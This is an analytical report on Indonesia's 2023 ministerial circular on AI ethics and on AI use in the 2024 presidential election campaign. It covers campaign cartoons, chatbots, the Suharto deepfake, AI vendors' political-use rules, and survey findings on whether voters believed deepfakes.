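# Indonesia's 2023 Circular on AI Ethics and the 2024 Election

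## What did the circular say, and to whom?

On 19 December 2023, Indonesia's Minister of Communication and Informatics, Budi Arie Setiadi, signed Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The circular is a short, non-binding statement of values for businesses and online services that work with AI. Budi's ministry, known as Kominfo, oversaw telecommunications and the internet. In 2024 the government renamed it the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, or Komdigi. His deputy, Nezar Patria, did much of the public explaining while officials drafted the text.

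Eight weeks later, on 14 February 2024, Indonesia held its general election. Three pairs ran for president and vice-president. Anies Baswedan, a former education minister and governor of Jakarta, ran with the party leader Muhaimin Iskandar. Ganjar Pranowo, a former governor of Central Java, ran with Mahfud MD, a senior minister in the outgoing government. Prabowo Subianto, a former general and the sitting defence minister, won with Gibran Rakabuming Raka, mayor of Surakarta and son of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo. According to Global Voices' *Lessons from Indonesia's 2024 election* (2024), the winning pair drew their strongest support from Gen Z and millennial voters.

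A circular letter (*surat edaran*) is a notice in which a minister gives guidance to named addressees. Law No. 12 of 2011 does not include circulars in its hierarchy of Indonesian regulations. In *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a written reply from the ministry's legal bureau to an enquirer at a Jakarta university, Nandini classes circulars as official documents for passing on instructions and notes that they carry no sanctions. Nandini says the ministry chose a circular because it could quickly fill a legal gap while officials worked on slower, binding rules. The list of addressees matters about as much as the list of values because, according to *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a client briefing from the Indonesian law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, a circular concerns only the parties it names.

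### From data scraping to nine values

Nezar announced the guidelines on 30 August 2023 at a forum on personal data protection in Bali. He said that developers who used scraping and crawling (automated collection of web material) to train AI still had to follow existing rules, according to Antara's *Ministry drafting AI use guidelines to protect personal data* (2023). VOI's *Kominfo Godok Regulation On The Utilization Of AI Artificial Intelligence In Indonesia* (2023) reported that he named copyright and respect for personal data as the limits.

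By November the list of concerns had grown. Kominfo Next's *Artificial Intelligence Wujud Baru Teknologi* (2023), an issue of the ministry's magazine, reports that Nezar named forgery, phishing, copyright, job losses and data privacy. On 27 November the ministry met with outside groups to collect comments on the circular. Nezar said the drafters were talking to academics, civil society and other ministries, including health and education, and that journalists could comment too. He also cited UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics as a reference for the government's approach.

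The draft from that period was narrower than the final text. Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as covering only firms under KBLI 62015, the Indonesian business classification for AI-based programming. The final text kept five of the draft's six values (inclusivity, humanity, security, transparency, and credibility and accountability) and dropped democracy.

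Democracy was fourth in the draft's list of values, between security and transparency. In the final version, accessibility is in that place, with a clause about every user's equal right to AI technology. Mondaq lists democracy without defining it, but the drafters may simply have renamed or rewritten the item, so the change may not have been related to the election two months later. They also added personal data protection, sustainable development and intellectual property at or near the end of the list.

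On 5 December Nezar hoped to publish the circular within the month, according to Tempo's *Indonesia to Issue Circular on AI Code of Ethics This Month* (2023). Two days later, *Ministry's AI guideline to prevent potential misuse* (2023), a Reuters story in The Jakarta Post, quoted a draft that asked developers to prepare for "AI use disasters" without explaining the term. On 13 December Budi said the guideline could still be a circular or a ministerial regulation, and that it was "just a starter" in either case, according to *Kominfo Ministry to Launch Ethical Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (Maharso and Alfarizi, 2023). He signed the circular on 19 December and presented it at a press conference on Friday 22 December.

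### Did the election prompt it?

At that press conference Budi called the circular a response to the rapid spread of AI in daily life, according to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023). Antara's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI* (2023) reports that he cited a global value for AI of 142.3 billion dollars in 2023 and a projected contribution to Southeast Asia's output of up to 1 trillion dollars by 2030, of which 366 billion would come from Indonesia. He also named two harms, biased information and the loss of jobs to automation. He does not mention the election in either report.

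Officials were thinking about AI and the election during the same months, and they came closest to joining the two subjects on 19 October. That day, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Minister Budi Warns of AI Misuse in the 2024 Elections* (2023), Budi warned that a faked voice or face could set people fighting during the election. In the same remarks, reported in Antara's *Pemilu 2024 Menkominfo ingatkan bahaya penyalahgunaan AI*, he said that the government was studying rules for AI, with a focus on ethics. An ethics circular followed two months later, which suggests a connection, but he was speaking about AI regulation in general and did not offer the coming guidelines as a remedy for election fakes.

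Nezar's statements also treated the circular and deepfakes as separate subjects. In mid-November he spoke about the ministry's efforts to anticipate deepfakes (video, images or audio made or altered with AI to show real people saying or doing things they did not). VOI's report, *Kominfo Anticipates Deepfake Abuse To Vulnerable Groups* (2023), is framed around the election and does not mention the circular. On 23 November, according to Kominfo Next, he said in Semarang that the misuse of algorithms could produce disinformation and that AI, especially generative AI, had to be transparent. On 5 December he gave the timetable for the circular and also warned that deepfakes were adding to "information chaos", a remark reported in VOI's *The Deputy Minister Of Communication And Information Remembers The Dangers Of Deepfakes*.

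The explicit claim that deepfakes led to the circular comes from journalists. Yuniar A. writes in *Indonesian government encourages ethical AI to tackle deepfakes* that their rise before the election prompted the ministry to issue it. The article is based on an interview with Usman Kansong, a director general at the ministry, but none of his quoted words make that connection. Thai PBS World's *Indonesia CSOs fight deep fake elections* places the ministry's advisories to AI companies after a series of incidents that includes a fake recording of Anies from late January 2024. If the circular was one of those advisories, that order is wrong for the recording, because Budi had signed the circular a month earlier.

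Others linked the circular to the election during the campaign or just after it. Four days before the vote, Juniarto (2024) asked in *AI in the 2024 Indonesian election* whether ethical guidelines were enough to deal with AI in politics. Two days after the vote, a commentary by RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, counted the circular among the countermeasures to AI propaganda. When asked how the ministry was handling election hoaxes, Budi named two other measures, counter-narratives and the removal of content, in Antara's *Dua langkah Kemenkominfo tangani hoaks Pemilu 2024 di ruang digital*. On this evidence, timing and public worry linked the circular to the election. Officials were dealing with both problems at once, and it would be surprising if one had no influence on the other, but they presented the circular as a policy for an industry.

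### The addressees

The circular went to businesses under KBLI 62015 and to public and private electronic system operators. An electronic system operator (PSE in Indonesian) is any body that runs an online service or other electronic system in the country. Public operators are state bodies, and private ones range from banks to social networks. Budi said the circular covered foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, and VOI reported that he named Meta and Google.

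This is a much wider audience than the draft had, though the published accounts leave it slightly unclear how much wider. As Assegaf Hamzah & Partners read the text, the main request applies to operators that carry out AI programming. In *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* (Susanto, 2023), Budi likewise refers to businesses "involved in AI-based programming activities" among public and private operators. On that reading, the request clearly covers a company that builds an image generator. A platform that only carries pictures other people made with the generator is also a named addressee, but little of what the circular requests applies to it in that role.

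The main request is modest. Addressees that do AI programming should write and apply internal guidelines on AI ethics. This was new for the operators, but Assegaf Hamzah & Partners point out that a ministry regulation, No. 3 of 2021, already required the KBLI 62015 firms to prepare and implement an internal policy on data and AI ethics. The circular gave those firms some idea of what the policy should contain.

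### What the text asked for

The circular has three parts: the values, how to put them into practice, and the responsibilities of those who develop and use AI. Tomofuji (2025), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, places the values at point 6(b), implementation at 6(c)(1) and responsibilities at 6(c)(2). The Indonesian wording of the clauses appears in InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit, Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI*. In English, and shortened, the nine values come to this:

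1. Inclusivity: AI work should pay attention to equality, justice and peace, and produce information and innovation for the common good.
2. Humanity: it should respect human rights, social relations, and people's beliefs and opinions.
3. Security: it should keep users and their data safe and put users' rights first, so that nobody suffers harm.
4. Accessibility: it should not discriminate, and every user has the same right of access to AI-based technology.
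5. Transparency: it should rest on openness about the data used, to prevent the misuse of data in developing technology.
6. Credibility and accountability: information produced with AI must be trustworthy, and someone must be able to answer for it, when it goes out to the public.
7. Personal data protection: AI work must protect personal data as the law requires.
8. Sustainable development and environment: it should weigh the effects on people, the environment and other living things.
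9. Intellectual property: it is subject to the existing law on intellectual property.

The circular's wording varies in force. The first three clauses say only that AI work "needs to pay attention to" something (*perlu memperhatikan*). The seventh and ninth values use firmer wording, but it refers to statutes that already bound everyone. The sixth is the exception, because it says "must" (*harus*) and the text cites no other law to support it. It also bears most directly on a campaign, since a fake recording of a candidate is AI-made information that reaches the public and that nobody should trust. The clause does not say how a company should prevent such a recording, or who is responsible when the toolmaker and the person who made the recording are different people.

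Under the implementation clauses at 6(c)(1), AI should support human activity and help users solve problems more creatively. Developers should help to educate the public in technical skills and in the ethical and social aspects of the technology. Clause (d) gives the government, providers and users the job of overseeing AI to prevent illegal uses, but assigns no specific task to any of them.

The circular then lists seven responsibilities at 6(c)(2). Addressees should protect the public, especially with regard to data; prevent racism and other conduct that harms people; use AI to improve innovation and problem-solving; and meet the regulatory obligations that apply to AI, to protect users' safety and rights. They should also attend to risk and crisis management, which is milder wording than the draft's "disasters". Under clause (f), developers should share information about the technology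 they are building, to prevent harm to users, the ministry or the public.

The most quoted responsibility is clause (b), on decisions. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners summarise it as a duty to ensure that AI is not the "sole determinant" of policies and decisions that affect human livelihood. The Indonesian text has no word for "sole". In it, the ministry asks addressees to make sure that AI does not operate as a maker of policy or of decisions "concerning humanity" (*menyangkut kemanusiaan*). On its face this is the stricter rule, since it would exclude AI from such decisions even if a human gave final approval. The law firm's version is easier to comply with and may well be what the ministry intended. A bank that uses a model to screen loan applications would still want to know which version to write into its internal policy, and whether a loan is a matter concerning humanity.

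### Two readings of "transparency"

Nezar suggested that the circular asked for AI-made content to be labelled, a practical matter for an election. At the press conference he said that an AI product should be accountable and transparent, and that to be transparent it should at least declare itself a product of generative AI. Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan* gives the remark in the original Indonesian, where the English loanword "declare" makes the meaning fairly clear. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners read transparency as applying to the data used, with the aim of avoiding its misuse.

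The circular's text supports the law firm's reading. Both sentences of the transparency clause, as InfoKomputer prints them, are about data, and neither mentions output. The first calls for openness about the data used in developing technology. The second permits, but does not require, businesses and operators to give entitled users access to information about how they handled data during development. A month earlier, in Kominfo Next, the ministry had also described transparency in generative AI as a way to establish the sources of data and avoid breaching copyright.

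Nezar's version has some support elsewhere in the circular. He began his remark with accountability, and a reader could argue from the sixth value that AI-made information is hardly accountable if the public cannot tell that it is AI-made. The duty to share information in 6(c)(2)(f) supports him less, because it concerns the development of the technology rather than individual pictures or recordings. Labelling is therefore a reasonable inference from the circular's spirit, and a company might have adopted it after listening to the deputy minister. But a company that read only the document could have written its ethics policy, published its data sources, and continued producing unlabelled portraits of candidates without departing from the transparency clause.

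### Whom the text left out

The circular is not addressed to political parties, candidates or campaign teams, and none of its values or responsibilities mentions them. It also does not address ordinary people who make fakes on their phones and post them. Before publication, officials had described a broader audience. Maharso and Alfarizi reported Nezar as saying that the guideline would serve everyone from businesspeople to communities, and the ministry's magazine promised a basic norm for both developers and users. The final text gives users rights to safety and equal access and a share in the vague task of oversight, but no duties about what they make or pass on.

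The circular could still cover some campaign work through the companies that did it. Juniarto describes pemilu.ai, a consulting service that used AI to write political content for candidates at the press of a button. Such a business seems to be an AI programming firm or a private operator, and probably both, so the nine values applied to it. A party that ran its own app might also count as an operator. The circular would not cover the politician who ordered the content or the volunteers who spread it.

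## How was AI used in the 2024 election campaign?

Most AI use in the campaign was open. The candidates' teams used it to generate pictures, answer voters' questions and track opinion online, and some boasted about it. Realistic fakes also spread. According to Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), they included a recording of the party leader Surya Paloh reprimanding Anies and a video of Prabowo speaking Arabic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses the 2024 campaigns in India and elsewhere, says that whether content is deceptive depends on whether the audience knows it is artificial. By that test, a cartoon is not deceptive, but it is harder to classify a lifelike picture that a campaign explains only after a complaint, or a labelled video of a dead president.

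Other countries had a similar mixture of uses. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, reports that people countering disinformation there had expected mainly deceptive portrayals of candidates and events, but saw relatively few deepfakes and a much wider range of other uses.

### The gemoy cartoon

Prabowo had lost two earlier presidential elections while presenting himself as a fiery nationalist. In 2024, aged 72, he ran as *gemoy*, Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. His campaign image became a cartoon with large eyes and chubby cheeks, which made Korean-style finger hearts and cradled his cat, Bobby. Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024), based on interviews with 26 people, traced the cartoon to Midjourney, an American image generator. The cartoon appeared on billboards across the country, on sweatshirts and stickers, and across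 TikTok. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* describes billboards and television adverts that showed both Prabowo and Gibran as cute youngsters.

About half of Indonesia's 205 million voters were under 40, and millions of them were not yet born when Prabowo's army career ended in the late 1990s. One first-time voter, a 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta, told Reuters that her main reason for choosing him was that he was gemoy (cute).

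Posts tagged #Prabowo had some 19 billion views on TikTok by early February. Anyone can use the tag, so the total includes ordinary footage and hostile posts as well as the AI art. It also equals more than 90 views per registered voter, so many of them must be repeat views. In a January poll by Indikator Politik, over 60% of Gen Z voters and 42% of millennials supported Prabowo, but he also had the president's implicit backing and the president's son as his running mate. Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on a survey of Indonesian voters, acknowledges that the effect of cartoon images is harder to judge than that of deepfakes.

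### Objections to an honest picture

The AI cartoon was clearly a cartoon and clearly supported Prabowo, but critics objected that it helped voters overlook allegations of human rights abuses against him. The army dismissed him amid those allegations, which he has always denied. *The Dark Side of Generative AI in Prabowo Subianto’s Presidential Campaign* (2024), an article in the student magazine Columbia Political Review, counts 22 reported abductions of activists and 13 enforced disappearances. It quotes Zachary Abuza, a professor, who thought Prabowo was trying to "whitewash his egregious past". In Rappler, a critic named Ningtyas blamed Prabowo's victory partly on poor teaching about the period of the alleged abuses, which made it easier to rebrand him, and said the AI cartoons contributed to his new image.

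The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury calls this kind of material "softfakes", meaning synthetic content that makes a candidate more appealing. Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand* discusses the term alongside older ones such as whitewashing, and compares Prabowo's relentlessly cheerful campaign with Ferdinand Marcos Jr's 2022 campaign in the Philippines. Asia Pacific Solidarity Network (2024) pointed out that disinformation can improve a candidate's image as well as attack an opponent.

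This objection applies to a great deal of campaigning, with or without AI. A human illustrator could have drawn the same round-cheeked general, and politicians were commissioning flattering portraits long before Midjourney. AI made such pictures cheap and easy to vary, which helped the campaign produce them at scale, but the campaign itself chose to stay silent about the 1990s. Adriansyah, a 25-year-old artist who made some of the Midjourney art on commission with his wife, Lusi Yulistia, thought the effect was good for politics because "AI gets people interested". He and the critics already knew how the pictures were made, so a label would not have settled their disagreement.

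### Apps, chatbots and a dashboard

A campaign app placed Prabowo's supporters in AI-generated scenes with him, such as a jungle trek beside Prabowo in a safari suit, and they shared the results on social media. This seems to be the app that Waty, Ihsan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Digital Imaginary Contens in the 2024 Presidential Election*, call fotober2.ai. Before uploading a photo, users had to give their gender, age range, province and body shape. They conclude that the app also served to profile voters. The app was open about its use of AI, but users who wanted a funny picture may not have realized why it asked these questions.

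In December 2023 the campaign's volunteer arm launched a second platform, PrabowoGibran.ai, to help what it called its 15,000 "cyber troop" volunteers follow opinion online and share AI-made art. Anthony Leong, the volunteer arm's national coordinator, told Reuters that the platform ran on OpenAI technology and in-house software. The campaign also launched a policy chatbot that December, but soon took it down because it listed seven pillars for the state ideology, Pancasila ("five principles").

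The rival campaigns had their own AI tools. In January, Anies's campaign launched a WhatsApp chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, that answered questions about his policies. Ganjar's campaign had a dashboard, also using OpenAI technology, that searched online data to predict talking points and send real-time alerts about him. Waty and colleagues also report a Ganjar chatbot and AI pictures of him in fashionable clothes. They found no evidence that Anies's team used AI images on social media. A few billboards carried AI images of him, but the researchers could not tell whether the campaign or independent supporters had put them up.

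Candidates for legislative seats could buy similar help. Yose Rizal, the consultant behind pemilu.ai, said he had sold its services to 700 of them, a number Reuters could not confirm. The software combined demographic data with material from social media and news sites, then wrote speeches, slogans and posts for a particular constituency. Candidates entered their priorities and chose how they wanted to come across, with "humble" and "religious" the most popular choices. Supporters of these tools argued that they gave minor candidates tailored campaigns that only major contenders could otherwise afford. Voters hearing a speech would not know that software had drafted it, just as they seldom know when a human speechwriter has.

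### What the AI companies allowed

Much of this work broke the suppliers' written rules. Duffy (2024), in *AI in Context*, quotes Midjourney's terms from February 2024, which barred customers from using the service to make images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election. The gemoy cartoon was made for a political campaign. Lusi acknowledged that the application limited political content, but said she used it only to change the character of an original photo to fit a theme. Neither Midjourney nor the Prabowo campaign answered Reuters' questions.

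OpenAI (2024) said on 15 January, a month before the vote, that it would not let people build applications for political campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how persuasive its tools could be. It also banned chatbots that pretended to be candidates, and said that its image generator, DALL·E, declined requests for pictures of real people. Reuters reports that OpenAI updated the rules on 10 January and that they covered campaign material targeted at specific demographics, which is a fair description of what pemilu.ai sold. Rizal replied that his product did not create campaigns and only supported candidates' decisions, but that is hard to reconcile with software that writes slogans.

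OpenAI told Reuters that it was investigating, and that a first review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election. Against this stand nine senior campaign staffers, who said OpenAI powered many of the tools, as well as Leong and Rizal, who said so on the record about their own products. Vendors do exaggerate, but they have little reason to invent a breach of their supplier's rules. Duffy thought it probable that OpenAI's knowledge of how people used its models did not match the reality, and doubted that any AI company could yet enforce such a policy. (Duffy also describes pemilu.ai as one of the apps Prabowo's campaign used. Reuters, the source for that passage, says only that Rizal sold it to legislative candidates.)

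The companies did act in the United States. In January OpenAI banned the developer of a bot for Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential hopeful, its first action under the campaign rules. GZERO's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that later in the year Midjourney refused even a request for an image of Joe Biden and Donald Trump shaking hands. These are only two cases, and they may reflect reporters' focus on the United States as much as the companies' own.

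Other suppliers were more permissive. Google said the only restriction on using its Bard chatbot in campaigns was a ban on misinformation. Its sales team had approached Rizal, who was testing a version of pemilu.ai that ran on Google's AI. A spokesperson for Microsoft's Bing image tool said public figures could ask for limits on images associated with their names.

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* still forbid images for political campaigns and also prohibit misleading people about an image's nature or source. OpenAI's current *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allow a campaign to use the models privately, to analyse data or help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to mass-produce messages or run a chatbot for voters. Under those terms, Ganjar's dashboard might be allowed, but Anies's chatbot would not be.

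### A balloon and some children

In November 2023, videos on social media showed a nonexistent Ganjar–Mahfud hot-air balloon floating around Monas, the national monument in central Jakarta. Waty and colleagues describe the videos as computer-generated imagery and report that some viewers tried to confirm the location. The campaign team said the balloon was a concept made with AI, a new way of advertising after vandals had damaged its billboards. The videos probably didn't change anyone's vote, but unlike the gemoy cartoon, they left some viewers unaware for a while that what they were watching was invented.

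In a more serious case the same month, private television stations aired a 30-second advert for Prabowo's promise of free milk for schoolchildren. According to Gutzy Asia's *Indonesian Election Supervisory Board to take action against early campaign ads* (2023), the advert showed well-fed children and families and ended with a cartoon Prabowo in primary-school uniform, holding a box of milk. An activist group, Radar Demokrasi Indonesia, complained to the election supervisor, Bawaslu, that the advert used minors and ran before the official campaign opened on 28 November.

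Budisatrio Djiwandono, the Prabowo-Gibran campaign's spokesperson and Prabowo's nephew, responded on 22 November that the advert contained no children and that AI had generated its images from text. According to Asia News Network's *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad* (2023), he said this kept the advert within the election commission's ban on using children in campaigns. He added that he could understand if some people mistook the characters for real children.

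The claim that the children were AI-generated came from the campaign itself. The campaign had good reason to make it, since it was the defence against the complaint, and none of the news reports describes an independent check of the footage. Chen, in *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*, a CNN story of 12 February, says the advert used AI children "to skirt" the rules. Whether that is fair depends on the purpose of the ban. If it protects children from political exploitation, an advert without real children does no harm. If it is meant to stop parties from winning votes with appealing young faces, the AI version has the same effect as the forbidden one. Viewers knew whose advert it was, but they could easily have been wrong about whether the children in it were real.

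AI-generated political advertising continued after the election. *Ethical considerations of using generative Artificial Intelligence in advertising* (Ratnasari and Sumartias, 2025) examines an AI-made advert for President Prabowo's free school meals that drew criticism. Komdigi, the ministry behind the ethics circular, released the advert.

### The return of Suharto

In January 2024, Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of Golkar and a candidate for the legislature, posted an AI-generated video of Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for 32 years, resigned in 1998 and died in 2008. In the video, which runs just under three minutes, Suharto wears a batik shirt and a black cap and asks Indonesians to vote for Golkar, the party through which he had ruled.

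Erwin posted the video on 7 January. *Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (Baharudin, 2024) gives that date for the post on X, and *Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik* (Subadi, 2024) gives it for simultaneous posts on TikTok, Facebook, X and Instagram. *Countenancing Disinformation* (Priyono, 2024) gives 8 January, but it cites the copy on Erwin's YouTube channel, which was uploaded a day later. BenarNews gives both "Sunday", which was the 7th, and 6 January, a Saturday, so its second date looks like a slip.

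Subadi prints the whole speech. The fake Suharto opens with an Islamic invocation, introduces himself as the second president and invites viewers to elect Golkar representatives who can continue his dream of progress. He recalls the thousands of primary schools built under his rule, and credits Joko Widodo and an earlier president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, with continuing his work on roads and dams. He wants stable food prices and a state food agency that fights rice hoarders. He also dreams of modern schools for AI and cyber security. He ends by again asking viewers to vote for Golkar on 14 February.

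On its face, the video was an advert for a party's legislative candidates, and it does not name Prabowo. Viewers could still associate it with him, because Golkar supported him and he had been both a general under Suharto and Suharto's son-in-law. But Waty and colleagues go a little far in treating the video as part of the Prabowo–Gibran campaign's own targeting of older voters.

Erwin's caption on X said that the video was made with AI, Baharudin reports, and Reuters says Golkar's Suharto clips were marked as AI-generated. The script's reference to Joko Widodo, who became president six years after Suharto's death, was another clue. Television bulletins and news sites soon explained that the speaker was not really Suharto. However, a caption is lost when someone downloads a video and reposts it.

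The makers used the image tools Midjourney and Leonardo AI for the face. For the voice, they combined software from ElevenLabs, an American voice-cloning company, with their own technology, according to Dara Nasution, a senior digital official at Golkar. Subadi thought the stare was too sharp and the gestures were stiff, but he found the voice a good imitation, including Suharto's Javanese habit of ending words in "-en".

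Roughly nine-tenths of the post's views on X came in the first five days, when the news coverage was also fresh. By then it had 4.2 million views and 1,200 comments. BenarNews reported at least 4.5 million views on 12 January, and Chen reported more than 4.7 million a month later.

Golkar defended the video. Erwin said it was meant to remind people how much their votes mattered. He wrote that he was proud of Suharto, who had developed the country, and that "Golkar was there". Dara called the videos "positive messages".

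Many online commenters were angry, mostly about the use of a dead man. Subadi sorted 305 comments from the four platforms and counted 134 as negative, 131 as neutral and 40 as positive. X had the highest share of negative comments, at 65 of the 100 sampled. The sorting is rough. One comment that thanks Suharto and predicts that his son-in-law Prabowo will carry on his ideals appears as an example of both the neutral and the positive group. The negative examples are more consistent, with commenters saying that Golkar should have let Suharto rest.

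Gugum Ridho Putra, who led an election advocacy group called TAPP, told BenarNews that without regulation AI could become a tool of unlimited propaganda that misled voters. The label partly addresses his concern. It does not address the objection from people who remembered Suharto's regime, under which historians estimate that between 200,000 and 800,000 people died in the anti-communist purge of 1965–66. Anton Pratama, a 55-year-old retired officer whose son had shown him the video, told Chen that the thought of Suharto being alive did not trouble him, but that he was afraid Suharto and his ideology were becoming popular again.

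## Did AI fakes reach and convince voters?

By the end of the campaign, about one in five Indonesian voters had come across each of its two best-known deepfakes, and most people who watched them had doubts. These findings come from a survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (ISEAS), a research centre in Singapore, and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) analysed the survey in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*.

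The survey was a panel, in which interviewers return to the same people. They questioned 2,020 eligible voters face to face in 34 provinces between 17 and 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign opened. In a second round between 2 and 9 February 2024, just before the campaign closed, they again questioned 2,020 people, 1,919 of whom had taken part in the first.

### A scolding and a speech

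In one fake video, Surya Paloh appears to scold Anies. Paloh chaired NasDem, one of the parties backing Anies, and Muhtadi and Wihardja suppose that the makers wanted Anies to look like his puppet. The other fake shows Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, apparently to help him with Muslim voters. Its makers altered a real speech he gave in Indonesian at the defence ministry. In The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election* (2024), the media researcher Nuurrianti Jalli explained that people see fluent Arabic as a good sign in a Muslim leader.

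In February the interviewers played both clips to every respondent, then asked whether they had come across each clip before and whether the event in it had really happened. For the scolding, 23.2% had seen or heard it before and 17.6% believed it was real. For the Arabic speech, 18.6% had seen or heard it before and 28.2% believed it was real. More people could believe the speech than had come across it before because even those new to it watched it in the interview before giving an opinion. The 28.2% therefore measures how convincing the clip was to people who watched it, not how many people it fooled during the campaign.

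The clip must have fooled fewer voters during the campaign, since those voters had to have both seen it and believed it. Muhtadi and Wihardja do not give that number, but we can make a rough estimate. If belief was as common among earlier viewers as among everyone else, about 5% of voters had seen and believed the Arabic speech, and about 4% (roughly 8 million of Indonesia's 205 million voters) had seen and believed the scolding. The real shares could be well above or below that, because some earlier viewers had probably also read that the clips were fake.

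Respondents could answer yes, doubtful or don't know. For the scolding, 68.4% answered "doubtful", and for the Arabic speech, 60.4% did. Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site, says that 60–75% of respondents "could identify" deepfakes. This overstates the result, because a person can doubt a clip without recognising it as a fake. Asking whether a speech really took place also hints that it may not have, and people scrolling through TikTok don't get that hint.

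Fulcrum also gives a result for a third clip, Golkar's AI video of Suharto. Although Suharto had been dead for 16 years, 14.5% thought the speech was authentic. Some of these respondents may have said yes to whatever an interviewer showed them. If so, the same is probably true of some of the 17.6% who believed the scolding was real.

### Loyalty and belief

Muhtadi and Wihardja examined whether voters saw and believed the fakes that suited them. A candidate's supporters may look for material that agrees with their views and avoid the rest (selective exposure), and may accept or reject the claims they encounter according to their loyalties (selective belief). In November, respondents had rated how likely they were to vote for each pair of candidates on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers tested whether those ratings predicted what the same people said about the clips in February, after controlling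 for age, gender, income, education and religion.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. For each extra point on the 0–10 scale, the odds of believing a clip are multiplied by the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no link, and a ratio below 1 means that keener supporters were less likely to believe the clip. Suppose the ratio for Anies and the scolding clip was 0.95. If a voter who scored Anies at 0 had a 20% chance of believing the clip, a voter who scored him at 10 would have about a 13% chance. The study's charts run only from 0.8 to 1.2, so a ratio of 0.95 is realistic.

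The clearest result is that the more a respondent had favoured Anies in November, the less likely they were to believe the scolding. This result is significant at the 95% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong in fewer than one survey in twenty. People who favoured Anies or Ganjar were also less likely to believe the Arabic speech, but only at the 85% level, which most researchers would consider too lax. Those links stopped being significant when the researchers accounted for who used TikTok for election news. Favouring Prabowo made no significant difference to belief in either clip.

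There was less evidence of selective exposure. The only significant link was that Ganjar's supporters were less likely to have seen the Arabic speech. Muhtadi and Wihardja suggest that these voters, who tend to be more pluralist, had different information networks from the Muslim voters the clip targeted.

The researchers tested twelve links (two clips, three candidates and two questions), and two were statistically significant at the 95% level. If the links were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result almost half the time. The result for Anies and the scolding clip deserves more trust than the other, because his supporters also rejected hostile stories elsewhere in the survey.

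Muhtadi and Wihardja argue that a fake seen during the campaign cannot have caused preferences they measured beforehand. This is true of the scolding clip, which went viral in January, but may not be true of the Arabic speech. They cite a hoax notice about the speech, published by Kominfo on 9 November, eight days before the first interviews. Some respondents may therefore have seen the speech before they scored the candidates.

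The researchers repeated the analysis with the preferences people gave in February. More links were statistically significant, and Prabowo's supporters now appeared more likely to have seen both clips and to believe the Arabic speech. Muhtadi and Wihardja treat this as stronger evidence of selective exposure and belief. The correlation is stronger, but it is weaker evidence of cause, since by February a voter might have favoured Prabowo partly because of the clip.

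Loyalty may not be the only reason Anies's supporters doubted the scolding video. NasDem had publicly responded to it, and people who followed Anies were probably more likely to hear the response. Respondents who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either clip than those who had not completed primary school. People with internet access were more likely to have seen the clips, but no more likely to believe them.

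### Stories made without AI

Interviewers also asked about political stories that did not involve AI, including the charge that nepotism influenced the Constitutional Court ruling that let Gibran run, since the chief justice was his uncle. In the survey, 48% had heard this and 31% believed it, so it reached at least twice as many people as either fake. Muhtadi and Wihardja class it as propaganda that is not necessarily false. The 31% is not quite comparable with the figures for the clips, because interviewers warned respondents that some of the stories were fake, which probably made them more sceptical.

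The partisan pattern was stronger for these stories. Anies's supporters were more likely than others to believe the nepotism charge, and Prabowo's were less likely. Anies's supporters tended to reject a false story that linked him to a corruption case over mobile phone towers, but were more inclined to believe a false story that Gibran had spent 500 million rupiah of state money on a fake Australian degree. Ganjar's supporters were less likely to believe that the Indonesian Communist Party had been preparing him for the presidency. Muhtadi and Wihardja conclude that AI fakes could be as polarising as older kinds of disinformation, and nothing in their results suggests that the 2024 fakes were more polarising.

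### Counting hoaxes

Fact-checkers found far more political hoaxes than at the previous election, but there is little sign that AI caused the increase. Mafindo, an Indonesian anti-hoax group, found 1,292 in 2023, about twice the 644 it found in 2019, according to *Melindungi Pemilih dari Disinformasi, Kolaborasi Multipihak Belum Efektif* (Koalisi Masyarakat Sipil Lawan Disinformasi Pemilu, 2024). *The Spread of Hoax News Increases During the 2024 Election* (Fajriansyah, 2024) reports that Mafindo's head, Septiaji Eko Nugroho, nevertheless thought the 2019 hoaxes had done more to divide society.

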